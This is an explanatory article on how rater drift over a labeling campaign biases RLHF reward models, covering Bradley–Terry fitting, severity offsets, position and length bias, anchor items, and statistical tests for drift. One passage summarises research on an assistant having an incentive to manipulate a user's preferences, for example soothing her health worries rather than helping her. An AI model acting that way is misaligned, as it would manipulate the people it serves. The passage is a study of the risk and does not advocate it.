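# Modeling time-varying annotator bias when training reward models

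## How reward models learn from raters, and what changes when raters drift

A reward model, usually adapted from a language model, takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters (also called annotators or labelers) compare a language model's responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model stands in for the raters because this last stage needs far more judgments than people could supply.

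*Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes a typical contract for collecting judgments, in which a labeling company delivers data weekly for about six weeks, with the early weeks used for calibration and much of the early data discarded. Larger projects run for months. In that time raters may change how they judge the same material, which is called rater drift. Several statistical corrections exist, and they differ in whether they recover a stable preference or only follow the latest raters' judgments.

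### From comparisons to scores

A rater can rate one response, for example 4 out of 5, or rank two responses by saying which is better and often by how much. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject that almost everyone trains on rankings and reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected". In his example from *Lecture 2*, a rater compares two answers to a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and describes its effect on blue light, while Response B attributes the color to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The rater picks A, and that choice is one training example. Developers can also use ratings, either by training the model to reproduce them directly or by pairing a higher-rated response with a lower-rated one and treating the pair as a comparison.

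The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It starts by giving every item a positive strength and setting the chance that A beats B equal to A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, the formula becomes

P(A over B, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons provide no information about the absolute level of the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), makes this point.

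Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which the rater chose response y_c and rejected y_r, the loss is

L(θ) = −log σ(r_θ(x, y_c) − r_θ(x, y_r)).

If the model scores the chosen response 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected response 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient on the two scores is nearly three times as large. When many raters judge the same pair and a share p of them choose A, the loss for that pair is lowest when A's score minus the other response's score equals log(p / (1 − p)). In the ideal case, the reward model therefore converts vote shares into score gaps, so any change in how raters vote changes the scores.

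In practice, developers add an output layer to a pretrained language model so that it produces a single number at the end of the response. They usually train for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Liu and colleagues show that training only the output layer is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same comparisons, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss, but a response's score is now a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen reference model.

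### Where the unchanging preference enters

To train on a whole dataset, one adds up the loss over all comparisons:

Σ_i −log σ(r_θ(x_i, y_c,i) − r_θ(x_i, y_r,i)).

The index i runs from the first comparison of the campaign to the last. The score r_θ depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the week or the rater, and every term has the same weight. The same function therefore has to fit judgments made in March and in June. This is the stationarity assumption, which is implicit in the formula.

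Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, spell out the assumption that each pair of responses has one fixed probability of preference, that every label is a noisy sample of it, and that enough labels will average the noise away. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, instead add time as a third input to the score, so that r(x, a) becomes r(x, a, t). They point out that without the time input, both reward modeling and DPO treat a real change in preference as label noise. Adding up the losses also treats the labels as independent, although *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) mentions that a person's preferences may shift while labeling many examples in a row.

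Suppose raters prefer the shorter of two answers 70% of the time in week one and 50% of the time in week six, and each week supplies half the labels. Fitting a reward model to week one alone gives a score gap of 0.85 between the answers, and fitting it to week six alone gives a gap of 0. The pooled data show a 60% preference and give a gap of 0.41, which matches neither week. The fitted model does not reveal the drift, because a 60–40 split looks the same as ordinary disagreement among raters.

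If raters' moods vary independently around a stable center, the effect shrinks as labels accumulate. A persistent shift in one direction remains, and more labels of the same kind only make the wrong estimate more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a case in which 20% of labels come from raters whose preference has moved by 15 percentage points. This moves the whole dataset by 3 points. For an evenly split pair, going from 0.50 to 0.53 shifts the score gap by about 0.12.

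The next stage of training can enlarge even a small shift of 0.12. At the theoretical optimum, the shift multiplies the odds of the favored response over the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. These figures are illustrative, and the two authors offer rater strain as a hypothesis to audit; they have not measured it in a real preference dataset.

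### Changes in outputs, in judging and in what people want

Labels can shift over a campaign for very different reasons. The least troubling is that raters are seeing different material. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model, describes weekly batches that added up to more than a million comparisons. Each improvement in the chat model changed the kind of answers it produced. According to the report, a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on answers unlike those in its training data, so Meta kept collecting comparisons on the newest versions. The share of near-ties, which are hard to predict, also grew over the 14 batches. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs they had marked "significantly better" but on only 54.7% of those they had marked "negligibly better" or unsure. A reward model's measured accuracy could therefore fall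 from month to month even if every rater judged consistently. Prompts can also change. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers Meta's next generation of models, describes making prompts more complex after each round to target areas where the model lagged.

Raters can also come to judge the same material differently. A rater who checks every factual claim in week one may, several hundred long answers later, pick whichever response looks more thorough. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under sustained strain come to favor responses that offer immediate and unconditional validation. The project itself can change how raters judge. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of the model for Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger began to overuse emojis. The team then adjusted its annotation guidelines, and a rater following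 the new ones might well reject a response that would have passed a month earlier. These changes add to raters' ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days chose the same side only 68% of the time.

Finally, what people want may change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who for health reasons asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and who later tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. Her wishes have changed, but she has not become a careless or tired judge of responses. New information can affect labels in the same way. Liu and colleagues use a real comparison in which the rater prefers an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president to one naming Jacob Zuma.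 Before February 2018, a sensible rater would have preferred the answer naming Zuma.

Having raters judge an old pair of outputs again would, in principle, distinguish a change in the outputs from rater fatigue or a change in preferences. If only the outputs have changed, raters should judge the old pair as they did before. But we couldn't tell from a different verdict whether a rater is tired or has new preferences, and some forms of drift never show up in comparisons at all.

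When a reward model becomes less accurate on newer data, it is hard to tell whether the raters have changed, as results from Nie and colleagues show. In comparisons where raters judged finished conversations, a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the rater's choice 72.5% of the time on its own batch, but only 56% to 58% of the time on the October, November and December batches. Rater drift could explain the drop, but a later model trained on all four batches reached 74% to 75% on each, so a single scoring function could fit both early and late labels. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the material changed more than the raters did. Responses from different months come from different chat models, and a flexible reward model might learn one standard for the older style of response and another for the newer.

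### Fixed standard or current preference

Before correcting anything, a team has to decide what to estimate. The target could be a fixed standard, meaning the judgments that one rubric or one reference period would give, or it could be what raters prefer now. In the example of the shorter answers, if week one is the standard, the correct score gap is 0.85 and the week-six labels are biased. The correct gap is 0 if the target is current preference, in which case the week-six labels are informative and the week-one labels are out of date. The pooled estimate of 0.41 is wrong for both targets.

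Nie and colleagues come close to a fixed standard in practice. They deliberately kept their annotation guidelines consistent, with minimal adjustments as the product evolved, and they credit this for making their batches compatible. Son and colleagues instead target the current preference, which they define as the score at the latest time step.

An AI system that interacts with a person over time can judge its actions by the person's initial preferences or by their preferences at each moment, and Carroll and colleagues show that both choices have drawbacks. If a therapy chatbot uses initial preferences, and its user at first endorses unhealthy thought patterns, it may keep encouraging them after the user would have begun to question them. A system that uses the preferences of each moment has an incentive to change the person into someone easier to please. For example, an assistant could soothe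 a user's worries about her health rather than help her eat well. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences count, and all eight either risk unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful.

A team running a labeling campaign faces a milder form of the same choice. A fixed standard preserves the mistakes in the original rubric, along with any preferences that people have since given up. Targeting current preferences means learning whatever the latest raters do, including the effects of fatigue and shortcuts, which hardly anyone would count as preferences worth learning. A team that wants to track real changes in preference still needs a way to separate them from changes in rating habits, and the comparisons alone will not provide it. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about differences between raters. They find it harder to decide which target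 to estimate, and a richer model does not settle that question.

### Measures of fit

The most common check on a reward model is pair accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy varies a good deal by subject. *DualEval* (2026) checked two reward models against human choices and found 57% for the weaker model on coding and 88% for the stronger one on mathematics. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, adds a stricter version in which the preferred response must outscore every alternative. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy may mislead unless the test pairs resemble what the language model currently produces.

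Pair accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap. On the week-one labels above, a model with the correct gap of 0.85 and a model with the pooled gap of 0.41 both get exactly 70%, because both rank the shorter answer higher. This is a serious problem for work on drift, because drift can halve a gap without reversing it.

Squared error does reflect the difference. It is the average of (prediction − observation)², where the model predicts either a rater's score or the share of raters who chose a response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the vote-share version on held-out prompts. The pooled model predicts that 60% of week-one raters chose the shorter answer, but 70% did, so its squared error is 0.01. The correct model has an error of zero.

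Log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the raters' choices. The training loss is the negative of this sum divided by the number of comparisons. Log-likelihoods closer to zero are better, and confident mistakes are penalized most. A model that gives both options equal probability scores −0.69 per comparison. On the week-one labels, the correct model scores −0.61 per comparison and the pooled model −0.63.

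All three measures depend on when the held-out labels were collected. A model that has learned the week-one standard perfectly has no error if week one is the target, but when tested on week-six labels it has a pair accuracy of 50%, a squared error of 0.04 and a log-likelihood of −0.78, which is worse than a coin toss would score.

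## Which kinds of drift reach the reward model, and when the data can reveal them

If a rater grows harsher over a campaign, a reward model trained on their comparisons may be unaffected. Harshness that applies equally to both responses in a pair does not change which one the rater chooses. It would, however, distort a dataset of absolute scores.

### When an offset cancels

Suppose response A has quality q_A, and rater j at time t perceives it as

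perceived quality of A = q_A − s_j(t) + noise,

where s_j(t) is the rater's severity, an offset that lowers everything the rater judges at that time. The rater perceives response B as q_B − s_j(t) + noise and picks whichever seems better. The choice therefore depends on

(q_A − s_j(t)) − (q_B − s_j(t)) = q_A − q_B,

plus noise, and severity has disappeared. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, described the rater's term as "eliminated experimentally". The design removes it before anyone fits a model, so nobody has to estimate severity or assume how it varies across raters. Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who developed this kind of scaling in the 1920s, had noticed the effect in judgments of handwriting. A generous mood raises a judge's opinion of one specimen, but it raises the other specimen at the same moment.

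British exam boards relied on this property to check one another's standards. *Paired comparison methods* (Bramley, 2007) describes an older procedure in which examiners kept their own board's standard in mind and judged whether another board's script was above or below it. A severe examiner might judge two scripts to be below the standard when a lenient one would judge both to be above it. Once the boards switched to comparing scripts directly, it no longer mattered where each examiner set the standard.

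The cancellation requires one rater to judge both responses at one time. It fails for pairs that a developer builds from scores given at different times. If a rater scores A in June and B in March, the difference between the scores is

(q_A − q_B) − (s_June − s_March).

If a rater scores response B, becomes 5 points stricter by June, and then scores response A, B comes out 2 points ahead even when A is 3 points better, and the training label is wrong. Scores from a single session are safer because subtracting one from the other removes the rater's offset, as long as neither score is at either end of the scale.

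Scores for identical material can differ by much more than 5 points. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines repeated ratings in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. One person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model twice, giving it 87 and 54. If this person always gave another answer 70, that answer would rank below the neutral one using the first score and above it using the second. Not all such gaps are drift. Another person gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt, and the 47 was probably due to careless reading. The paper classifies only one of its cases, 2%, as a genuine change in preference.

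### Drift that survives a comparison

Other changes in judging do affect comparisons. A fuller model of the choice, when the rater sees A first, is

log-odds of choosing A = a_t(q_A − q_B) + w_t(x_A − x_B) + κ_t.

The slope a_t is how strongly the rater responds to a difference in quality, x is a visible feature such as length, w_t is the extra weight the rater gives that feature, and κ_t is the advantage of being shown first. With a slope of 1 and no biases, a quality gap of 1 in A's favor gives A a 73% chance of being preferred.

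Position bias is the easiest of these to handle. If κ is 0.4, the first of two equally good responses wins 60% of the time. Randomizing the order nearly removes the effect on the pair above, where A's average chance falls only from 73.1% to 72.4%. But if a team always shows the newest model's response first, the full 0.4 is added to that model's apparent quality. Showing the same pair in both orders reveals the bias, because the two log-odds are the gap plus κ and the gap minus κ, so half their difference is κ. *DIAL* (2026), which studies language models as judges, treats display order as a variable that varies between comparisons. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) puts position bias in the same class as home advantage in sport.

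*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives a general test for such terms. The data can identify the items' scores and the effects of other variables together if the design matrix has full rank, meaning that no variable is an exact combination of the others. A design that shows every new output before every old one fails this test, because "shown first" and "new" then describe the same outputs.

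A fall in slope is harder to spot. A tired or hurried rater may still prefer the better response but do so less reliably. Halving the slope turns the 73% chance into 62%, and a reward model fitted to those labels learns a gap of 0.5. If all raters lose slope together, their labels look as though the outputs had become more alike. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives each judge a separate slope and shows that comparisons identify the scores and slopes only up to a common shift and rescaling. For example, doubling every slope and halving every score leaves all the predictions the same. One version of the framework lets a judge's slope vary with the length of the question, which matters because the material in a campaign often gets longer. In *Llama 2*, the average example grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in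 the fourteenth, so any fall in slope there could have come from longer reading rather than a change in the raters.

Raters may also come to value particular features more. Suppose response A is better than B by 1, but B is 200 words longer, and raters begin to give an extra 0.5 for every hundred words. This cancels A's advantage, and its chance of being preferred drops from 73% to 50%. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons determine only the sum of quality and the feature's contribution, not how much comes from each. One batch therefore can't show whether raters overvalue length or longer responses contain more useful material.

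A change in the weight raters put on length is easier to detect than the weight itself. If raters judge the same pairs in March and June, quality and length stay fixed, so a shift in log-odds that grows with the length difference suggests that the weight on length has changed. Whether that change counts as bias still depends on the target. Estimating bias terms can also reduce accuracy. On a simulated judge with no bias, the bias-aware model in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found 79% of the top items, while plain Bradley–Terry found 86%.

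Raters who may call a tie need a threshold below which a difference doesn't count, and that threshold can move. Bramley reports that examiners differed in how broadly they understood "equal", and that the British paired-comparison studies allowed no ties. Organizers told examiners to toss a coin if they really couldn't decide. Reward-model projects often record grades of preference instead. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta trained on pairs that raters marked "better" or "significantly better" and discarded similar ones. If raters had become more reluctant to say "better", fewer pairs would have reached the training set. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap inside the loss. In the larger of two versions it tested, the margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a near-tie. A rater who moved a pair down one grade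 would have changed what the model learned, even while choosing the same response.

### Better outputs or stricter raters

Meta attributed the growing share of near-ties in its Llama 2 data to better chat models, which made it harder to choose between two good answers. That is plausible, but the share would also grow if annotators widened their threshold for calling a tie. Meta was also adding raters and asking for harder prompts over the same period.

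An absolute score is quality minus severity, plus noise. If we add 5 to the quality of every output in a batch and 5 to the raters' severity, every score in the batch stays exactly the same. We can't detect this change, even with more scores of the same kind.

Suppose that in March the outputs have an average quality of 60 on a 100-point scale, and we define the raters' severity that month as zero, so the mean score is 60. By June a new model produces outputs that are 5 points better, but the raters have become 5 points stricter, so the mean is again 60. A team watching the mean would see no progress. A reward model trained to reproduce the scores would give a June response of quality 64 a score of 59 and rank it below a March response of quality 61.

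Fitting an offset for each batch doesn't solve this. Both means are 60, so the estimated severity is the same for both batches and the error remains. If the raters hadn't changed, the June mean would have been 65, and a batch offset would have subtracted the extra 5 points as leniency. When every batch comes from a new model version, "June batch" and "new model" refer to exactly the same scores, so the offset includes both the model's improvement and any change in the raters.

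Comparisons remove the effect of rater severity, but if raters only compare responses from the same batch, their choices provide no direct evidence of how much better the June outputs are than those in the other batch. Adding any constant to all the June scores would leave every predicted choice unchanged. A neural reward model still places both batches on one scale because it applies the same function to all responses. But it extrapolates from features the responses share, and no rater has checked the result.

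### Designs that separate severity from improvement

Language examiners face the same difficulty when different raters mark different candidates. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes gives an example with four raters and ten candidates. In one design, two raters mark one group of candidates and the other two mark the rest. If the first pair gives lower marks, nobody can tell whether those raters are severe or their candidates are weak. In another design, each rater marks only three or four candidates, but all four mark candidate 10. This shared candidate puts all the raters on one scale, even though the design collects fewer marks than the first.

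A single rater can also provide the link. Eckes analyzed a real writing exam in which one of 18 raters marked two essays from each colleague's pile. Without that rater, the other 17 would have split into three groups that had marked no essays in common.

In a labeling campaign, the most direct way to link batches is an anchor item, a response that raters score again in a later batch. In the example above, an anchor that scored 60 in March would score 55 in June. The response hasn't changed, so the 5-point fall measures how much more severe the raters have become, and the steady batch mean implies that the new outputs are 5 points better. The number of repeats needed depends on how noisy individual scores are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that in the more widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice, so a team has to plan for repeat ratings.

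Raters who work on both batches can also link them if their own severity stays fixed. *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time* (O'Neill, 1999) describes how this can fail when four raters, A to D, take part in two administrations of an exam. If only one rater's severity changes relative to the others, it is reasonable to treat that rater as a new person and link through the remaining three. But if A and C appear more lenient relative to B and D, we can't tell from the scores whether A and C relaxed or B and D became stricter. O'Neill recommends using more raters who took part in both administrations and preferring those with a stable history, which makes a correct guess more likely but not certain.

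If raters judge old and new outputs in the same session, their severity doesn't have to stay stable over time. When a rater compares a March output with a June output in one sitting, that day's severity applies to both and cancels, so the choice is direct evidence of whether the outputs improved. Teams can do the same with absolute scores by putting old and new outputs in the same session's queue.

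If raters score all the old outputs in the morning and the new ones after lunch, fatigue becomes another difference between the models. Shuffling the queue spreads fatigue across both models' outputs, and randomizing which output appears on the left does the same for position bias. *Rating, Judges and Fairness* adds that randomly assigning work to judges can stand in for direct links, because each judge then receives material of about the same average quality. Across months, this only works if old outputs stay in the pool, because the June model's outputs did not exist in March.

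These comparisons form a graph, with responses as points and a line between any two that a rater has compared. Two responses can be placed on one scale from comparisons alone, without assumptions about their features, only if a path connects them. One line between the March and June groups is enough in principle, but any estimate of how the two groups compare then depends on that one pair. In *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2024) derive exact conditions for identifying ranking models whose variables change between comparisons, and their estimates converge at rates that depend on how well connected the graph is.

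A path isn't quite enough either. As Bramley notes, a script that wins every comparison has no finite score, because the data can't show how far ahead it is. The same would happen if June outputs won every comparison with March outputs. A useful set of links therefore includes some pairs close enough in quality that the older response sometimes wins.

### Drift that all raters share

Having several raters judge the same responses in each batch is common practice, and it reveals when one rater moves away from the rest. It can't reveal a change that all of them share. Write each rater's severity as a common part plus an individual part:

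s_j(t) = m(t) + d_j(t).

Subtracting one rater's score from another's on the same response removes m(t), just as comparing two responses removes severity. If two raters score a response at 60 and 63 in March, and score one of equal quality at 55 and 58 in June, they differ by 3 points both times, so their agreement looks stable even though both have become 5 points stricter. O'Neill's check would miss this too, since it relies on unchanged relative positions as a sign that severity hasn't changed. The change in m(t) can show up only if raters rejudge material from the earlier period.

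Shared drift is likely whenever raters see the same changing material, but its direction is hard to predict. For example, serious errors become rare as a chat model improves. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) discuss two opposite effects of rarity on perception. In most visual-search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment with dots ranging from blue to purple, people who saw fewer blue dots began calling more of the ambiguous ones blue. Which effect occurs depends critically on whether people receive feedback on their answers. Raters could therefore start overlooking real errors or penalizing trivial ones, though experiments with colored dots are only a rough guide to how people judge long answers.

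Working conditions are another possible cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that strained raters come to favor immediate validation, which amounts to a change in the weight on a feature. This change would not cancel out in pairwise comparisons, since one response usually validates more than the other, and if the change persists, averaging does not remove it either.

Correlation between raters makes any shift in their labels harder to measure, but it doesn't change the size of the shift. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and each gives one label. If labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 labels are only as informative as about 48 independent ones. A held-out test set labeled by the same raters wouldn't reveal their bias, because a reward model that had learned it would score well.

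This is still a hypothesis, with no new preference data to support it. Most of the evidence on strain comes from content moderation, and the correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. The two authors describe what would count for and against the hypothesis. If strain carries over from moderation work, a rater's earlier assignments should predict later preferences. If distressing prompts in the comparison task itself are the cause, preferences should shift within a session as those prompts accumulate. Stable labels after controlling for topic, model version and rubric would weaken the hypothesis. Their proposed pilot study with public models could show whether the predicted style appears in model outputs, but not whether rater strain caused it. Testing the cause requires controlled experiments or records of individual raters, which companies rarely publish.

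### What response times add

Binary choices don't record how long the rater took to decide, which could be a useful clue. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study whether a transformer can adapt to a new rater without retraining, given a few of that rater's comparisons as input, in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that raters differ only in the weights.

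Sun and colleagues analyze a simplified one-layer transformer in which the input comparisons affect the prediction only through a single average. Each comparison contributes the difference between the two options' features, with a plus or minus sign for the choice. This average doesn't grow in proportion to the rater's preferences. For reward gaps of 1, 2 and 4, the average signed choice is 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96, so strong preferences become hard to tell apart. The transformer applies one fixed linear rule to the average, and no such rule can correct this distortion for every possible rater. Sun and colleagues prove that for some raters the predictions stay wrong even with unlimited comparisons.

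The theorem covers only a transformer with a fixed linear rule, though they present the result as a basic limit of binary labels. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on the new rater's choices would recover the weights as labels accumulated, if the pairs varied enough in their features.

Response times remove the curve. Sun and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option builds up noisily until it reaches a boundary and the person decides. (The "drift" in the name is the average speed of this build-up and has nothing to do with rater drift.) A larger reward gap leads to faster decisions. With boundaries at plus and minus one half,

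average signed choice ÷ average response time = 2 × reward gap.

The ratio is proportional to the gap, so the fixed linear rule now works. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a closely related model, which becomes Bradley–Terry if you ignore the response times.

In simulations with a small GPT-2 model, adding response times to choices raised accuracy on an unfamiliar type of rater from 69% to 88%, but lowered it on familiar types from 93% to 91%. Sun and colleagues also used a dataset of 42 people choosing between gambles over food. With 16 example choices, accuracy on unfamiliar people rose from 63% to 71%. Neither test involved people reading and comparing chatbot answers.

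Besides response times, the theory requires several raters who share exactly the same reward, so that averaging their choices and times removes the noise. It also requires every rater's decision boundaries to stay fixed. A rater who becomes hasty over a campaign violates this last condition. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the boundaries move to half their former distance. The rater now chooses the better response 62% of the time, as if the slope had halved, so the gap estimated from choices alone is 0.5. The response-time formula gives a gap of 2 because decisions have become much faster. In this idealized model, the geometric mean of the two estimates is the correct value of 1, which suggests that response times could help separate haste from a real change in preference. A team would have to estimate the boundary in each period rather than assume it.

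Reading time is a more ordinary obstacle. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) mentions an extension of the drift-diffusion model that includes the time people need to process the alternatives. If reading takes as long as deciding and the analysis doesn't separate the two, the estimated preference gap is half what it should be. Reading two long answers probably takes most of the response time, so a rater who learns to skim would appear to have developed stronger preferences.

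## Measuring drift with repeated items

A team can check whether raters have changed by having them judge the same anchor items again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, lists annotator drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Hidden repeats are one way to carry out these checks.

### Records and hidden repeats

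For every judgment, a team should record the rater, the batch, the exact time of submission, the model version that produced each response, which response appeared first, and the rubric version the rater was following. A date alone isn't precise enough to show changes within a session. The rubric version matters because raters who change their judgments on the day new guidelines arrive are probably just following them.

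*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows how useful the order of judgments can be. It uses CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which each person labeled 200 small images, with 10 attention checks mixed in. Accuracy averaged 94.9%, but one person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got sharply worse. Without the order, this person would look moderately careless throughout. The decline was detectable without repeated items because the images have correct answers. Preferences have no answer key, so a rater's later judgments have to be compared with their earlier judgments of the same items.

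*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a light version of the procedure, in which 5% to 8% of each rater's items are repeats chosen at random. Each repeat appears at least 20 items after the original, preferably in a new session. In the paper's example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per judgment, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. For high-stakes datasets, the paper suggests having the same raters rejudge 20% to 30% of the items after one or two weeks.

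Repeated items need to be chosen at random. If a team repeats only the responses that scored above 90, the second scores will probably be lower even if the raters' standards haven't changed, because some of the first scores were high by luck. Raters also shouldn't be able to tell which items are repeats. A rater who recognizes an item may give the remembered answer, which makes judgments look more stable than they are. Recognition is harder to prevent late in a campaign, when a response from an early model may stand out among better ones.

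Items repeated within a batch mostly measure ordinary noise, because the rater has had little time to change. Items repeated from an earlier batch measure the same noise plus any drift, so a team needs both kinds to separate drift from noise. If raters agree with themselves less often within the June batch than within the March batch, their slope may have fallen.

### Testing for a direction

For scores, the test starts by subtracting the first score from the second for each repeated item. If n differences have mean d and standard deviation s, then

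standard error = s / √n, and t = d / (s / √n).

A t above 2 or below −2 suggests a shift in one direction. The calculation has to keep the sign of each difference. If one rater's differences alternate between +20 and −20 and another's are all −5, the first rater is noisy but has a mean shift of zero, while the second has become 5 points stricter. One consistency measure that Ghafouri and colleagues propose is the share of repeats within 15 points of the original, which is 0% for the noisy rater and 100% for the drifting rater.

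For binary labels, such as acceptable or unacceptable, only the items whose label changed are informative about the direction of drift. If b labels moved from acceptable to unacceptable and c moved the other way, McNemar's test checks whether the split between b and c is more uneven than noise alone would explain. When many labels changed, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When few changed, an exact version of the test uses the binomial distribution with probability 1/2.

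Pairwise choices need one more step because "A" and "B" are arbitrary labels. A team has to code each choice by a feature it suspects of influencing raters, for example whether the rater picked the longer response, and then count how many repeated choices changed toward or away from that feature. It should choose the features in advance, since a search through dozens of them will turn up a few apparent shifts by chance.

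Split-half reliability, a common check, can't replace these tests because each random half contains both early and late labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly splits its labels into random halves and compares the results. The reliability is 0.975 when the ads are marked as ads and 0.966 when they aren't. These high values show that the overall preferences depend little on which labels are in the sample, but they don't show whether preferences changed over time. In the earlier example, where support for the shorter answer fell from 70% to 50%, both halves would show about 60% and agree almost perfectly.

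### How many repeats

If the differences between repeat scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, 36 repeats give a standard error of 15 / √36 = 2.5. An estimated shift of 5 points is then two standard errors from zero, which is just enough to detect. But if the true shift is exactly 5 points, the estimate will fall below that threshold about half the time. To detect such a shift 80% of the time, a team needs about 70 repeats.

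A standard deviation of 15 may be too low. For closely similar items in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues report an average absolute difference of 23.7 points, with a standard deviation of 22.2. If increases and decreases balance out, the signed differences have a standard deviation of about 32, and reaching a standard error of 2.5 takes roughly 170 repeats. Some of these pairs contained different responses, so true repeats may be less noisy. A team could estimate its own standard deviation with a small pilot.

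In the $5,000 example, each rater judges 100 repeats. With a standard deviation of 15 points, that gives a standard error of 1.5 points for the whole campaign. If the repeats are spread over six batches, each batch has about 17 and a standard error of 3.6 points, so a 5-point shift in one batch could easily go unnoticed. Checking many raters also produces false alarms. Among 50 raters who haven't changed, two or three will show a shift of more than two standard errors by chance.

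Pooling raters helps detect a shift they share. If ten raters have all shifted by the same amount, 36 repeats from each give a standard error of 0.8 points for the average shift. If their true shifts vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error for the average shift among raters in general is about 1.8 points, and more repeats from the same ten can't bring it below 1.6.

Detecting drift in binary choices takes far more repeats. Suppose raters change 32% of their choices when they see a pair again. Then 32 of 100 repeats will change, and those changes must split at least 23 to 9 to be significant on the exact test, which is a net shift of 14 percentage points. In the illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, strained raters moved the whole dataset by 3 points. Putting a shift of that size two standard errors from zero would take about 1,400 repeats.

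### How often raters contradict themselves

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal details. When they repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden, they agreed with themselves in 51 (68%) and disagreed in 24 (32%). Allowing for sampling error, the true rate of self-agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the range is probably wider because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people.

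A 68% agreement rate doesn't require any drift. If a rater chooses one response with probability 0.8 on each occasion, independently, the two choices match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In the Bradley–Terry model, a choice probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the changed choices moved toward or away from the personalized answers, which a test for drift would need to measure.

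Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They counted two ratings as a contradiction if the same rater scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and in 240 of 673 pairs (36%) in PluriHarms. For the median rater, the share was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

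Neither dataset gives a true test-retest rate. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so its pairs are different prompts on the same subject. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 contradictions involved identical responses. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. It was 55% in a robustness check that used the same similarity cutoff but a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs.

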